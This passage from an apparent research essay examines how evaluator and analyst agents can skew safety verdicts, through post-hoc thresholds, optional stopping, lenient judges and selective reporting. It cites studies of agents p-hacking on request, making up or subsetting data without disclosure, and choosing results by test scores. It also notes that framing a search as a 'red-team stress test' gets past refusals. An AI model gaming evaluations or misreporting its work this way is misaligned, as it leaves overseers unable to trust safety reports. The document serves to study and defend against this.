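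Testing on more requests does not remove systematic differences between specifications, and it can make a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose a lenient judge would label 4.5% of this model's answers harmful, regardless of sample size. With that judge, the model passes 71% of the time on 200 requests and 87% of the time on 2,000. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger systematic difference. Changing the program that extracts final answers from a model's text raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the text was identical.

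### Aggregation, attempts and the threshold

Three of the choices from the earlier list can change a verdict without any luck. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 2% of 100 requests about fraud, 3% of 100 about weapons and 9% of 400 about hacking. The simple average is 4.7%, which is a pass. The pooled rate is 6.8% (41 harmful answers out of 600) and the worst rate is 9%, both fails. The simple average gives each kind of harm equal weight, while pooling gives each request equal weight. Both are easy to defend, and neither always favours the model. If the rates were 9% on each of the two small sets and 2% on the large one, the simple average would be 6.7% and the pooled rate 4.3%. An agent that picks the rule after seeing the rates can pass the model in both cases.

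Under the formula 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, more attempts at a request make the model more likely to produce a harmful answer at least once. If each try has a 2% chance of producing one, five independent tries have a 9.6% chance. The model passes if the evaluator counts single tries and fails if the evaluator counts requests that produce a harmful answer on any try. The 9.6% is an upper limit. If the model always answers the same 2% of requests harmfully and the rest safely, five tries still give 2%. Real models fall in between, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns against assuming that repeated answers are independent. It also notes that some harmful outputs may be as rare as one in a million. Ten tries at a prompt would almost never reveal an output that rare, but a product with enough users would.

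Reports don't always make clear which of the two rates they give. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reports that the model's response was worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses out of the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

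The threshold is the easiest choice to abuse, because a threshold set after the score is known can always be met. A model that scores 6% passes if the threshold is then set at 7%. *PRISM* (2026), a study of altering the internal activity of tool-using models, openly reports an example. After the researchers had seen the results, a reviewer suggested treating differences of up to seven points between two methods as negligible. All five comparisons fell within that margin. The researchers labelled the analysis exploratory and wrote that the margin had not been independently shown to be negligible. An evaluator agent could leave out those caveats and report only the margin and the five successes without stating anything false.

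The choice between the measured rate and the top of its interval also matters with real data. In *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.61% (95% interval 1.94% to 6.10%).

### Stopping when the score looks good

An agent that watches results arrive can also choose when to stop, which statisticians call optional stopping. Suppose it plans 200 requests but checks the running rate after every 50, and stops with a pass as soon as the rate is 5% or lower. This gives it up to four chances to pass, and the rate is noisiest at the early checks. The 6% model passes 42% of the time at the first check and 61% of the time overall, compared with 34% if the agent always finishes. The report can still look normal, because a 50-request test with 2 harmful answers is plausible. Simmons and colleagues found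 a similar effect in simulations. A researcher who started with 10 people per group, tested again each time one person was added to each group, and stopped at significance or at 50 per group found a nonexistent effect 22.1% of the time.

Stopping a test early is fine as long as the stopping rule doesn't depend on the verdict, and it can save a lot of money when tests are expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. In nine runs, it stopped when the 97% interval was narrower than five points. This cut the number of planned trials by 57–97% and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. A five-point interval can easily straddle a 5% threshold, so a safety test like the running example would need a narrower interval.

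A stopping rule based only on the interval's width would also tend to end the search too early when successes are rare, because intervals are narrow near zero. Pilditch's software therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### When the wanted result is that nothing turned up

In psychology, a small sample makes it harder to reach significance even when an effect is real. In safety evaluation, developers usually hope to find nothing, so a small sample makes it easier to get the result they want. With 20 requests, a 5% threshold allows one harmful answer, and the model that answers 6% of requests harmfully passes 66% of the time.

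Biologists sometimes prefer nonsignificant results too. When they assign animals to groups at random, they like to show that the groups didn't already differ in traits such as body size. Chance alone should produce a significant difference in 5% of such tests. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) preregistered a search of behavioural ecology journals and found that only 4 of 250 articles (1.6%) reported a significant difference. They suspect that most of the missing results went unreported, but they couldn't rule out "reverse P-hacking", in which researchers adjust the data or the analysis until a difference disappears.

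A result of zero harmful answers looks especially reassuring, so it is worth calculating what it rules out. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no harmful answers in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 50 tries this gives 5.8%, so 50 clean tries don't show that the rate is below 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, or 6% here. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula has the advantage of also working at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for 50 clean tries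 rises to 8.8%.

Kaur applies this to existing benchmarks and argues that they are useful but insufficient. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would pass all of them only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that below 5%. For harms as rare as one in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that a clean result can't establish the absence of such harms on a benchmark of any feasible size, and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

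All of these figures assume a test that an unsafe model would sometimes fail. Kaur quantifies this for red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to provoke harmful output. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur recommends measuring the first rate on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but says almost no laboratory publishes it. A hundred attempts that each build on the last count as one trial, so an agent that reported them as a hundred separate trials would make its evidence look much stronger than it is.

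### Equivalence testing

The statistical remedy is to require the evaluator to show that the harm is small. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method for comparing two groups. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. Each test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, one in each direction. If the researcher can reject both assumptions, they may conclude that any difference is too small to matter. A result that is merely "not significant" does not support this conclusion, because a small enough sample will produce one whatever the true difference is.

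A safety threshold calls for a one-sided test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the harmful rate is 5% or more, and rejects this assumption and passes the model only if the upper 95% bound is below 5%. With 200 requests, this rule allows at most 4 harmful answers instead of 10. The table compares the two rules for the model whose true rate is 6%.

| Requests per set | Measured rate at most 5%: one set | Best of five sets | Upper bound below 5%: one set | Best of five sets |
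|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 34% | 87.5% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 14% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Under the stricter rule, the evaluator can no longer benefit from running a small test. No model can pass with fewer than 59 requests, even with a perfect record. But good models fail more often. A model with a true rate of 3% passes only 28% of the time with 200 requests, and its developer would need about 630 for an 80% chance of passing. That seems a reasonable burden to put on the party that controls the size of the test, at least where requests are easy to run. Where each trial takes an expert a day, the burden might rule out testing altogether.

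Developers often make a different claim, that a new model is no less safe than the last one. Singh gives the number of items needed to show that two models' scores are within a margin *M* of each other, with an 80% chance of success if they are truly equal:

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *M*)²,

where *d* is the share of items on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If two models differ on 6% of requests, the evaluator needs 928 requests for a margin of two points and 3,710 for one point. Singh developed this for compressed models, which are copies that need less memory, and audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had declared a margin in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points on a mathematics test, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the items, and the 1,000 items fell well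 short of the 2,730 needed for a two-point margin.

Equivalence tests have begun to appear in safety research. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used one with a two-point margin to test whether scaffolds change safety scores, on the grounds that a smaller difference could hardly affect a decision to release a model. Only four of its 12 scaffold-benchmark comparisons showed equivalence within that margin. One scaffold had an overall effect that was statistically significant but smaller than two points, and so too small to matter by that standard.

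With this method, the evaluator's freedom lies in choosing the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to set the margin before they see the data and to base it on something practical, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that its data support and lets readers judge whether it is tight enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes a similar approach but cautions that such a margin only excludes larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. An evaluator agent that reports the tightest supported margin has no reason to adjust it, but somebody must still decide whether the model passes.

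No choice of margin helps against a biased judge. If the agent finds a judge that labels only 2% of the 6% model's answers harmful on average, the model will pass the stricter rule 63% of the time with 200 requests and almost every time with 2,000.

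## What AI data analysts do when several analyses are defensible

The calculations so far show how much freedom an evaluator agent has, but not whether agents use it. The closest evidence comes from data analysis. Several groups of researchers have given AI agents a dataset and a question that allows more than one defensible analysis, hinted at the answer they wanted, and recorded the agents' responses.

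### How far human analysts differ

These experiments copy a kind of study first done with human analysts. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football records and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams' prior beliefs explained little of the difference.

In a larger project, Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams data from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys attitudes in many countries, to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Here too, the first analysis found no strong link between the teams' beliefs and their results. But George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the project in 2026 and found that teams with anti-immigration views tended to report negative effects and teams with pro-immigration views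 positive ones. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) compared the 42 teams with a stated position. For a one-point rise in the share of immigrants, the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by 2.8 percentage points on average.

### Agents with orders to find support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with AI agents. They used three datasets: the referee data, a randomised trial of whether AI help makes programmers slower, and a long-running American election survey. The researchers fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, but each agent chose its own variables, exclusions and statistical model. Two Claude models and two Qwen models did the analysis, each under five personas (sets of instructions about what kind of analyst to be).

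An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%) and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or unsuitable statistics.

| Persona | What the prompt adds | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
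| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a paper depends on it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, in capitals, and keep it out of the report | 57% |

AI analysts given the last persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than those given the first, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 points on the programming trial. Discarding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. Results differed only modestly between the negative and positive personas, which included a belief but no instruction to search.

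The confirmation-seeking prompt is long and specific, telling the agent to try many transformations and subgroups, use one-sided tests, avoid held-out data and leave out unfavourable robustness checks. Few principals would write all that down, so the 66 points measure how far an obedient agent can go but are weak evidence of what an agent does unprompted. The auditor is also a weaker safeguard than its rejection rate suggests. It let through 43% of the runs under the strongest prompt, so someone who made five independent attempts would get at least one past it 94% of the time. Because the auditor was the same model as one of the analysts, its low rejection rate for that analyst (18%, against 48% for Qwen3 Coder) could reflect better work, leniency or both.

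Agents refuse some requests of this kind. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on data from four published papers that had found no significant effect. Both agents refused an outright request for significant results and called it misconduct. But Miao and colleagues, summarising this study and the one by Bertran and colleagues, write that explicit prompts can still get agents to inflate their estimates, while a hint about direction has a modest effect.

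The wording of the confirmation-seeking prompt suggests why a refusal offers limited protection. The prompt describes the exercise as a "red-team stress test" and requests "defensible" evidence throughout, so the agent never has to agree to anything that sounds like misconduct. A developer who wanted a favorable safety result could describe the search similarly, for instance as a check that the harm rate isn't overstated.

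### Agents told only what to believe

Miao and colleagues gave their agents a belief but did not tell them to confirm it. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree and wrote two personas for each. On immigration and on whether coffee is good for health, one persona was "pro" and the other "anti". On whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight, one persona believed in the effect and the other was sceptical. Each prompt stated the belief in one short paragraph and ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

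The agent was Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. After the last round, it picked one of the 100 models to report. Twenty agents per persona worked on each question, producing 160 reports in total, of which 137 passed a review by another AI. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

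On immigration, the pro and anti agents' reported estimates differed by 0.020 on average, 72% of the gap between the human camps. The two agent camps differed far more in statistical significance than the human camps did. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant if its Z is above about 2 or below about −2. The average difference in Z between camps was 0.6 for humans and 5.7 for agents. A reader who looked only at significance would have seen the two agent camps make confident, opposite claims.

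On the other three questions, the reports also leaned towards the stated belief. The sceptics, who of the groups here most resemble a safety evaluator hoping to find nothing, reported smaller effects than the believers.

#### What the agents explored and what they selected

Human studies usually record only the final analysis, but these agents logged all 100 models, so Miao and colleagues could track how the gap grew. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results on all four questions. Their average results diverged over the next nine rounds, and the models they finally reported were even further apart.

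Miao and colleagues attributed the gap's growth from round one to round ten to exploration, and its further growth from the round-ten average to the reported model to selection. Suppose the averages differ by 0.001 in round one and 0.012 in round ten, and the reported estimates differ by 0.020. Exploration then contributes 0.011 and selection 0.008. The 0.020 is a real figure, but the 0.001 and 0.012 are invented for illustration. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question. The division between them is rough because an agent could report a model from any round.

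The agents differed in which measure of immigration they explored. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants living in a country or the flow of new arrivals, and flows tend to give more positive results in these data. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents.

In one example from the agents' notes, two agents with opposite beliefs ran almost the same simple regression and got a small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to compare each country with itself over time. That is a sound statistical objection. Across all the logged analyses, comparing each country with itself made a positive result somewhat less likely, so the agent wasn't simply choosing a method that would favour its belief. But only the agent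 whose belief the result contradicted looked for a flaw, much as the evaluator agent reread only the 12 answers its judge had labelled harmful.

#### Scrambled data

Miao and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the immigration data contain two real effects and each persona noticed a different one. They shuffled the immigration measures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which left only accidental links between immigration and attitudes. Agents with opposite beliefs still reported estimates that differed by 0.008 on average, far more than chance would explain.

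Both groups had the same shuffled file, so the difference must come from how they analysed it. But it was only two-fifths as large as the difference on the real data. A motivated analyst can probably make more use of real patterns, such as the one that separates stocks from flows, than of noise.

#### Could a reviewer tell?

The AI reviewer (Codex with GPT-5.4) passed 86% of the reports, with no significant difference between opposing personas. Miao and colleagues also asked three people with doctoral-level statistical training to review 40 of these reports, chosen at random, and judge whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The human and AI reviewers read a summary about as detailed as a published paper and did not know how many other models the agent had fitted.

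These figures show that a belief-driven analysis can easily pass review. They are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound, because the reviewers often disagreed. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), about as often as two reviewers would agree if one passed 78% of analyses at random and the other 86%. Many of the analyses may therefore have been flawed without either kind of reviewer reliably knowing which.

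The experiment's main limitation is that its design created the opportunity to report selectively, because every agent had to fit 100 models and report one. An agent that could stop after three models, or had to report every model it fit, might have behaved differently.

### Choosing an analysis and choosing the verdict rule

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, used the same immigration data and let their agents report all their estimates. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each wrote a plan, fitted as many models as they liked, listed the estimates in a table and concluded whether the results supported the hypothesis.

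Choosing an analysis, which produces the estimates, is separate from choosing a verdict rule, which turns a set of estimates into a conclusion. In the 5% example, an agent could publish all eight harm rates and then either pass the model because seven are under 5% or fail it because one is not.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent 20 times with no steer and 20 times with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis" that immigration reduces support for social policy. (Their methods section describes this prompt differently, as an order to audit an earlier study that had found no effect.)

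| | Claude Code, no steer | Claude Code, instructed | Codex, no steer | Codex, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded in its favour | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit verdict rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. It did change its methods, but this had little effect on the overall spread of results. For example, the share of its statistical models that adjusted for fixed differences between countries and between years fell from 67% to 45%. Someone who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had done almost nothing.

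That conclusion depends partly on what Alizadeh and colleagues counted. They told the agent to select results, then measured the share of favourable estimates among all the models it had listed, which selection doesn't change. Selection could only affect the written conclusion, and they did find an effect there. Overlapping confidence intervals also don't show that the estimates stayed the same. An increase from 18.7% to 26.0% may be real, and ruling it out would take an equivalence test with a margin.

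#### Did the agents avoid stating a rule?

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to agents avoiding a rule for what would count as support. Under the instruction, fewer of Claude Code's plans stated such a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one found in favour. The agent openly loosened a rule in only three runs. In one, it saw the results and then wrote that 16 of 18 effects in the right direction would be enough. In another, it acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary and then chose the more favourable one.

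Rule avoidance can't fully explain the reported counts. If 18 steered runs supported the hypothesis and 10 to 12 of those had no rule, then 6 to 8 of the 8 steered runs with a rule also supported it. Without steering, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported it. Dropping the rule from three more plans can't account for 16 more favourable verdicts.

The rules seem to have constrained the instructed agents less. Six of the unsteered plans required a certain number of separate tests to be significant, which is hard to satisfy, but only two of the instructed plans did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. So a written rule gave little protection when the agent that wrote it already knew which answer its principal wanted and nobody made the agent apply it.

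The instruction affected Codex much less. Codex stated a rule slightly more often under the instruction, but it also more often used rules that let either the stock or the flow of immigrants provide the support (five runs, up from one). The share of its estimates that were significantly against the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the instruction did not steer its analyses, which is puzzling, because steering would produce fewer unfavourable estimates. The intervals overlap, so the fall may be due to chance.

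Human analysts' verdicts can also drift from their estimates. Among the 73 human teams, the share of favourable estimates explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Nobody has given human teams the same instruction as Claude Code, so we don't know whether they would have resisted it better. The large effect also comes from just one agent, one prompt and one question.

### Why a stated belief moved the estimates in only one study

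Alizadeh and colleagues also ran each agent 20 times with a prompt describing it as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and so favours tougher immigration laws. This prompt resembles the anti-immigration persona of Miao and colleagues, but it hardly moved the average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the stated belief. The human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, and the neutral teams averaged −0.001.

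| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a rerun on GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Comparison | One belief against its opposite | One belief against none |
| Search | 100 models in ten rounds, with results after each | A written plan, then as many models as the agent chose |
| Estimate counted | The one the agent reported | The average of all it fitted |
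| Effect of the belief | A gap of 0.020 | No detectable shift |

#### One reported result or many

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, because averaging all of an agent's models hides any selection among them. The measure can't explain all of it, because the gap Miao and colleagues found was already present in the round-ten averages, before any agent had chosen what to report.

Of the results Alizadeh and colleagues report, the verdicts come closest to measuring selection under a stated belief. Claude Code's favourable verdicts rose from 2 to 5 out of 20, an increase of 15 percentage points (95% interval roughly −8 to +38), and Codex's rose from 3 to 4. These numbers are as consistent with a moderate effect of belief on verdicts as with no effect.

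#### The size of the search

Feedback is a more promising explanation for the difference between the two experiments than the number of models fitted. Claude Code fitted about 50 models per run in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, compared with 100 in the one by Miao and colleagues. Alizadeh's agents wrote a plan before fitting anything, while Miao's saw results nine times before deciding what to try last. In the first round, before they had seen any results, Miao's agents also showed almost no gap.

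Feedback seems to have less effect on agents that have no preference. The agents that He, Wu and colleagues tested also saw their results for ten rounds but had no stated belief, and searching added few false positives. Bertran and colleagues gave agents a belief and let them iterate freely, but did not require a long search, and found a modest effect. A large gap appeared only when a belief was combined with a long search and feedback. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this combination is only the best-fitting explanation for the gap.

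Fixing the quantity in advance does not appear to make much difference. When Miao and colleagues reran the immigration question with one prescribed measure of immigration and one prescribed outcome, a similar gap remained.

#### Opposite beliefs against one belief

Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposing beliefs, so the gap they found combines the effects of both beliefs. Alizadeh and colleagues tested only the anti-immigration side. Negative estimates, which fit that belief, were already common, making up 71% of the analyses that Miao and colleagues retained. An agent that expects a negative effect and finds one right away has no reason to keep looking. If the pro-immigration agents accounted for most of the gap, the two results would hardly conflict. Miao and colleagues also ran agents with no stated belief for their specification curve, so they could probably check this in their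 logs.

#### Models and wording

Newer models might be harder to sway. The gap appeared with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so it is unlikely to be specific to one company's agent, but Alizadeh and colleagues used a different model.

Some evidence suggests that better models are no more resistant to a user's preferred conclusion. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated the prices of 50 hospitals before and after a merger, with a price rise of 7–10% in three of six departments and none in the others, so they knew the right answer. Fourteen models analysed the data under three wordings of the request. In the neutral wording, the user wanted "to determine whether" hospitals raise prices; in the other two, the user wanted "to show that" they do or do not. The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2,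 were generally the most easily swayed. Their estimates shrank sharply when the user wanted to show no rise.

Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst sees more ways to do an analysis and reads more into a request. However, they counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so a model that calculated the same 2% rise and then called it negligible would appear to have changed its estimate. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from changes in the models' conclusions rather than in their calculations.

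The prompts that said "Use the attached dataset to show this effect" also differ from a stated belief because they can be read as an order. They did not ask for rigour, whereas the personas of Miao and colleagues did. The personas' beliefs paraphrased positions from the research literature, which may have suggested respectable methods. The prompt in the other immigration study stated a political commitment in one sentence, which a model might treat as something to guard against. No experiment has isolated the effect of these differences in wording. Swapping the prompts between the two immigration studies would be a simple way to start.

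### From data analysis to safety evaluation

All of these tasks are statistical analyses of an existing file. The percentages can't be carried over to safety evaluation, but some of the mechanisms probably can.

An evaluator agent that sees the harm rate after every change of judge or exclusion rule is much like an agent in round five of ten. It doesn't need to be told to pass the model if it can tell what result the team hopes for. If feedback is what lets a belief affect the agent's choices, then hiding the harm rates until those choices are final should help more than an instruction to be rigorous, which Miao and colleagues gave every agent.

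Evaluators who publish every score are still free to choose the rule for reaching a verdict. Anthropic, for example, turned from Opus 4.6's benchmark scores to a staff survey as the deciding evidence, without changing the scores. A numerical threshold removes some of this freedom, since "at most 5%" is harder to reinterpret than "the hypothesis is supported". But evaluators can still choose which rate to compare with 5% and what to conclude when the rates disagree.

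The choice of agent also affects the analysis, even when the prompt doesn't hint at an answer. In Alizadeh and colleagues' unsteered runs, Claude Code's main analysis normally included the stock and flow of immigrants together, while Codex's took them one at a time. None of the 342 models from a sample of 20 human teams combined them as Claude Code did. Running one agent 20 times is a poor substitute for asking 20 people, because its runs tend to make the same choices. Evaluator agents might likewise have different default definitions of a harmful answer, in which case the person choosing the agent would also be choosing the definition.

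Bertran and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them deviate from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. For that analysis, at least, a full description of the method left little room for estimates to vary, although these agents were not told to look for a particular answer.

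These experiments leave much of what makes safety evaluation different untested. Most of the prompts are requests to find an effect, whereas a developer usually wants to find none; the sceptical personas and Allen and Peterson's "did not raise prices" wording are the closest substitutes. No agent was judging a model from its own family or had reason to think that a wrong answer could lead to the release of something dangerous, which might make it more careful. An evaluator agent also produces much of its own data by writing the requests and deciding how hard to press the target model and when to give up. An experiment that starts from a finished file of survey answers can't measure those choices.

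## What AI research agents do when they choose benchmarks and metrics

Some AI agents run whole machine-learning projects, and they make choices that the data-analysis experiments left out. They pick the benchmarks, produce the results, choose a metric and decide which run to write up. They resemble evaluator agents more closely than data analysts do, except that they usually try to show that a new method works, not that a model is safe.

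Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source programs that use language models to take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers looked for four faults: picking easy benchmarks, training on the test data, reporting whichever metric makes the result look best, and using test scores to choose which result to report.

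### A task with known difficulty

Luo and colleagues invented a task instead of using real benchmarks, which a language model may have seen in training or may pick simply because they are popular. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts some rows and rejects the rest. For example, it might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system has to develop a method that predicts which rows the rule accepts. Because the researchers wrote the rules and made the data, they knew how hard each dataset was and the highest score a system could get honestly.

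### Which benchmarks they chose

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Each was harder than the one before in only one way: it had a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. The system saw the datasets in random order under meaningless five-letter names. Each name had a "state-of-the-art" score beside it, supposedly the best result from earlier methods, and easier datasets had higher scores. The system had to choose four datasets for its experiments.

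Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. Random selection would produce that set about once in 4,845 tries. When the researchers removed the published scores, the share barely changed (79.6% of 927 runs).

The scores affected the AI Scientist v2's choices. Without them, it chose fairly evenly among five levels of difficulty, picking the easiest 18.0% of the time. That share rose to 47.1% when it had the scores.

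Luo and colleagues recorded the systems' benchmark choices before the systems had run any experiments, so neither system had results showing how its method would do. This weakens the credit they give the systems for not choosing benchmarks on which their own methods happened to do well. The systems probably didn't often switch benchmarks later. In a pilot study, Agent Laboratory kept the benchmarks it had chosen, and The AI Scientist v2's papers generally followed its initial plans.

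The preference for benchmarks with high published scores could be innocent, since a high score may suggest that a benchmark is well established, but in safety testing it would still lead agents to choose lenient tests. For example, an agent with this preference that consulted the results collected by Li, Fung and colleagues would favour InjecAgent, on which ten of 11 models had a perfect record. Agent Laboratory's habit instead means that whoever writes the list of candidate tests largely decides which ones the agent runs.

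### What they did with the test data

Luo and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items to detect systems that trained on test data. A method that learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no evidence of this.

In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71% where the ceiling was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. In another run it made up its own data, and the reason recorded in the logs was to speed up training or prototyping. It didn't disclose the change in either of the resulting papers. The AI Scientist v2 used a subset or made up new data in five of its 20 runs, four of which scored between 97% and 100%. It sometimes left this out of its papers too.

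*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to working with such agents, gives a similar example. An agent changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation" and happened to get better scores. Convenience is a plausible motive in all these cases, and it makes the problem harder to spot because the agent won't show any intent to cheat. If an evaluator agent swapped slow or awkward requests for simpler ones, its report could still name the original benchmark.

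### Which metrics they reported

The metric test needed two measures that were equally good, so that no system could have a proper reason to prefer one. Both are weighted versions of accuracy:

weighted accuracy = (sum of *C*ᵢ over the items the method got right) / (sum of *C*ᵢ over all items).

In shape-weighted accuracy, *C*ᵢ is the number of different shapes in row *i*, and in colour-weighted accuracy it is the number of different colours. Luo and colleagues could then lower either score by mislabelling some of the test rows that counted most towards it. When they mislabelled the rows with the most shapes, a simple baseline method scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted metric and 71.5% on the colour-weighted one. When they mislabelled the rows with the most colours, it scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted metric and 61.6% on the colour-weighted one.

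They also varied which metric the prompt listed first, and ran each system ten times per combination.

| Listed first | More flattering metric | Agent Laboratory reported | The AI Scientist v2 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | Shape only: 10 | Both: 5; shape only: 2; neither: 3 |
| Shape | Shape | Shape only: 10 | Both: 4; neither: 6 |
| Colour | Colour | Both: 10 | Both: 6; neither: 4 |
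| Colour | Shape | Both: 7; shape only: 3 | Both: 7; neither: 3 |

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose the flattering metric. The clearest evidence against deliberate choice is in the top row, where Agent Laboratory reported only the less flattering metric in all ten runs. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the list. In the bottom row, it reported only the flattering metric in three runs, but with ten runs per combination, that could easily be chance.

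The test has two weaknesses. The two requested metrics differed by only three to five points, so a system had little to gain by choosing between them. And in 16 of its 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced both metrics with something else, such as training loss or a measure of its own. The test compares only the requested metrics, so it can't show whether those substitutes made the results look better. Any substitute would be a problem in a safety evaluation, because a 5% threshold set for one metric means little for another.

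### How they chose which result to report

The remaining test did find what the researchers feared. Machine-learning researchers normally train on one part of their data, compare versions on a second part (the validation data), and leave a third part (the test data) untouched until the end. If they use test scores to choose a version, the winner's score is too high, because picking the best of several scores favors versions that scored well partly by luck.

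Both systems use an internal reward function, which scores their experiments, to decide which ones to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and selected five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. In a second version, they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. If the reward function ignored test scores, a system would have picked the same candidates in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

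| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so both systems must have been using them. The AI Scientist v2 relied on them so heavily that about half the time it picked the candidate that did worst on the other measures.

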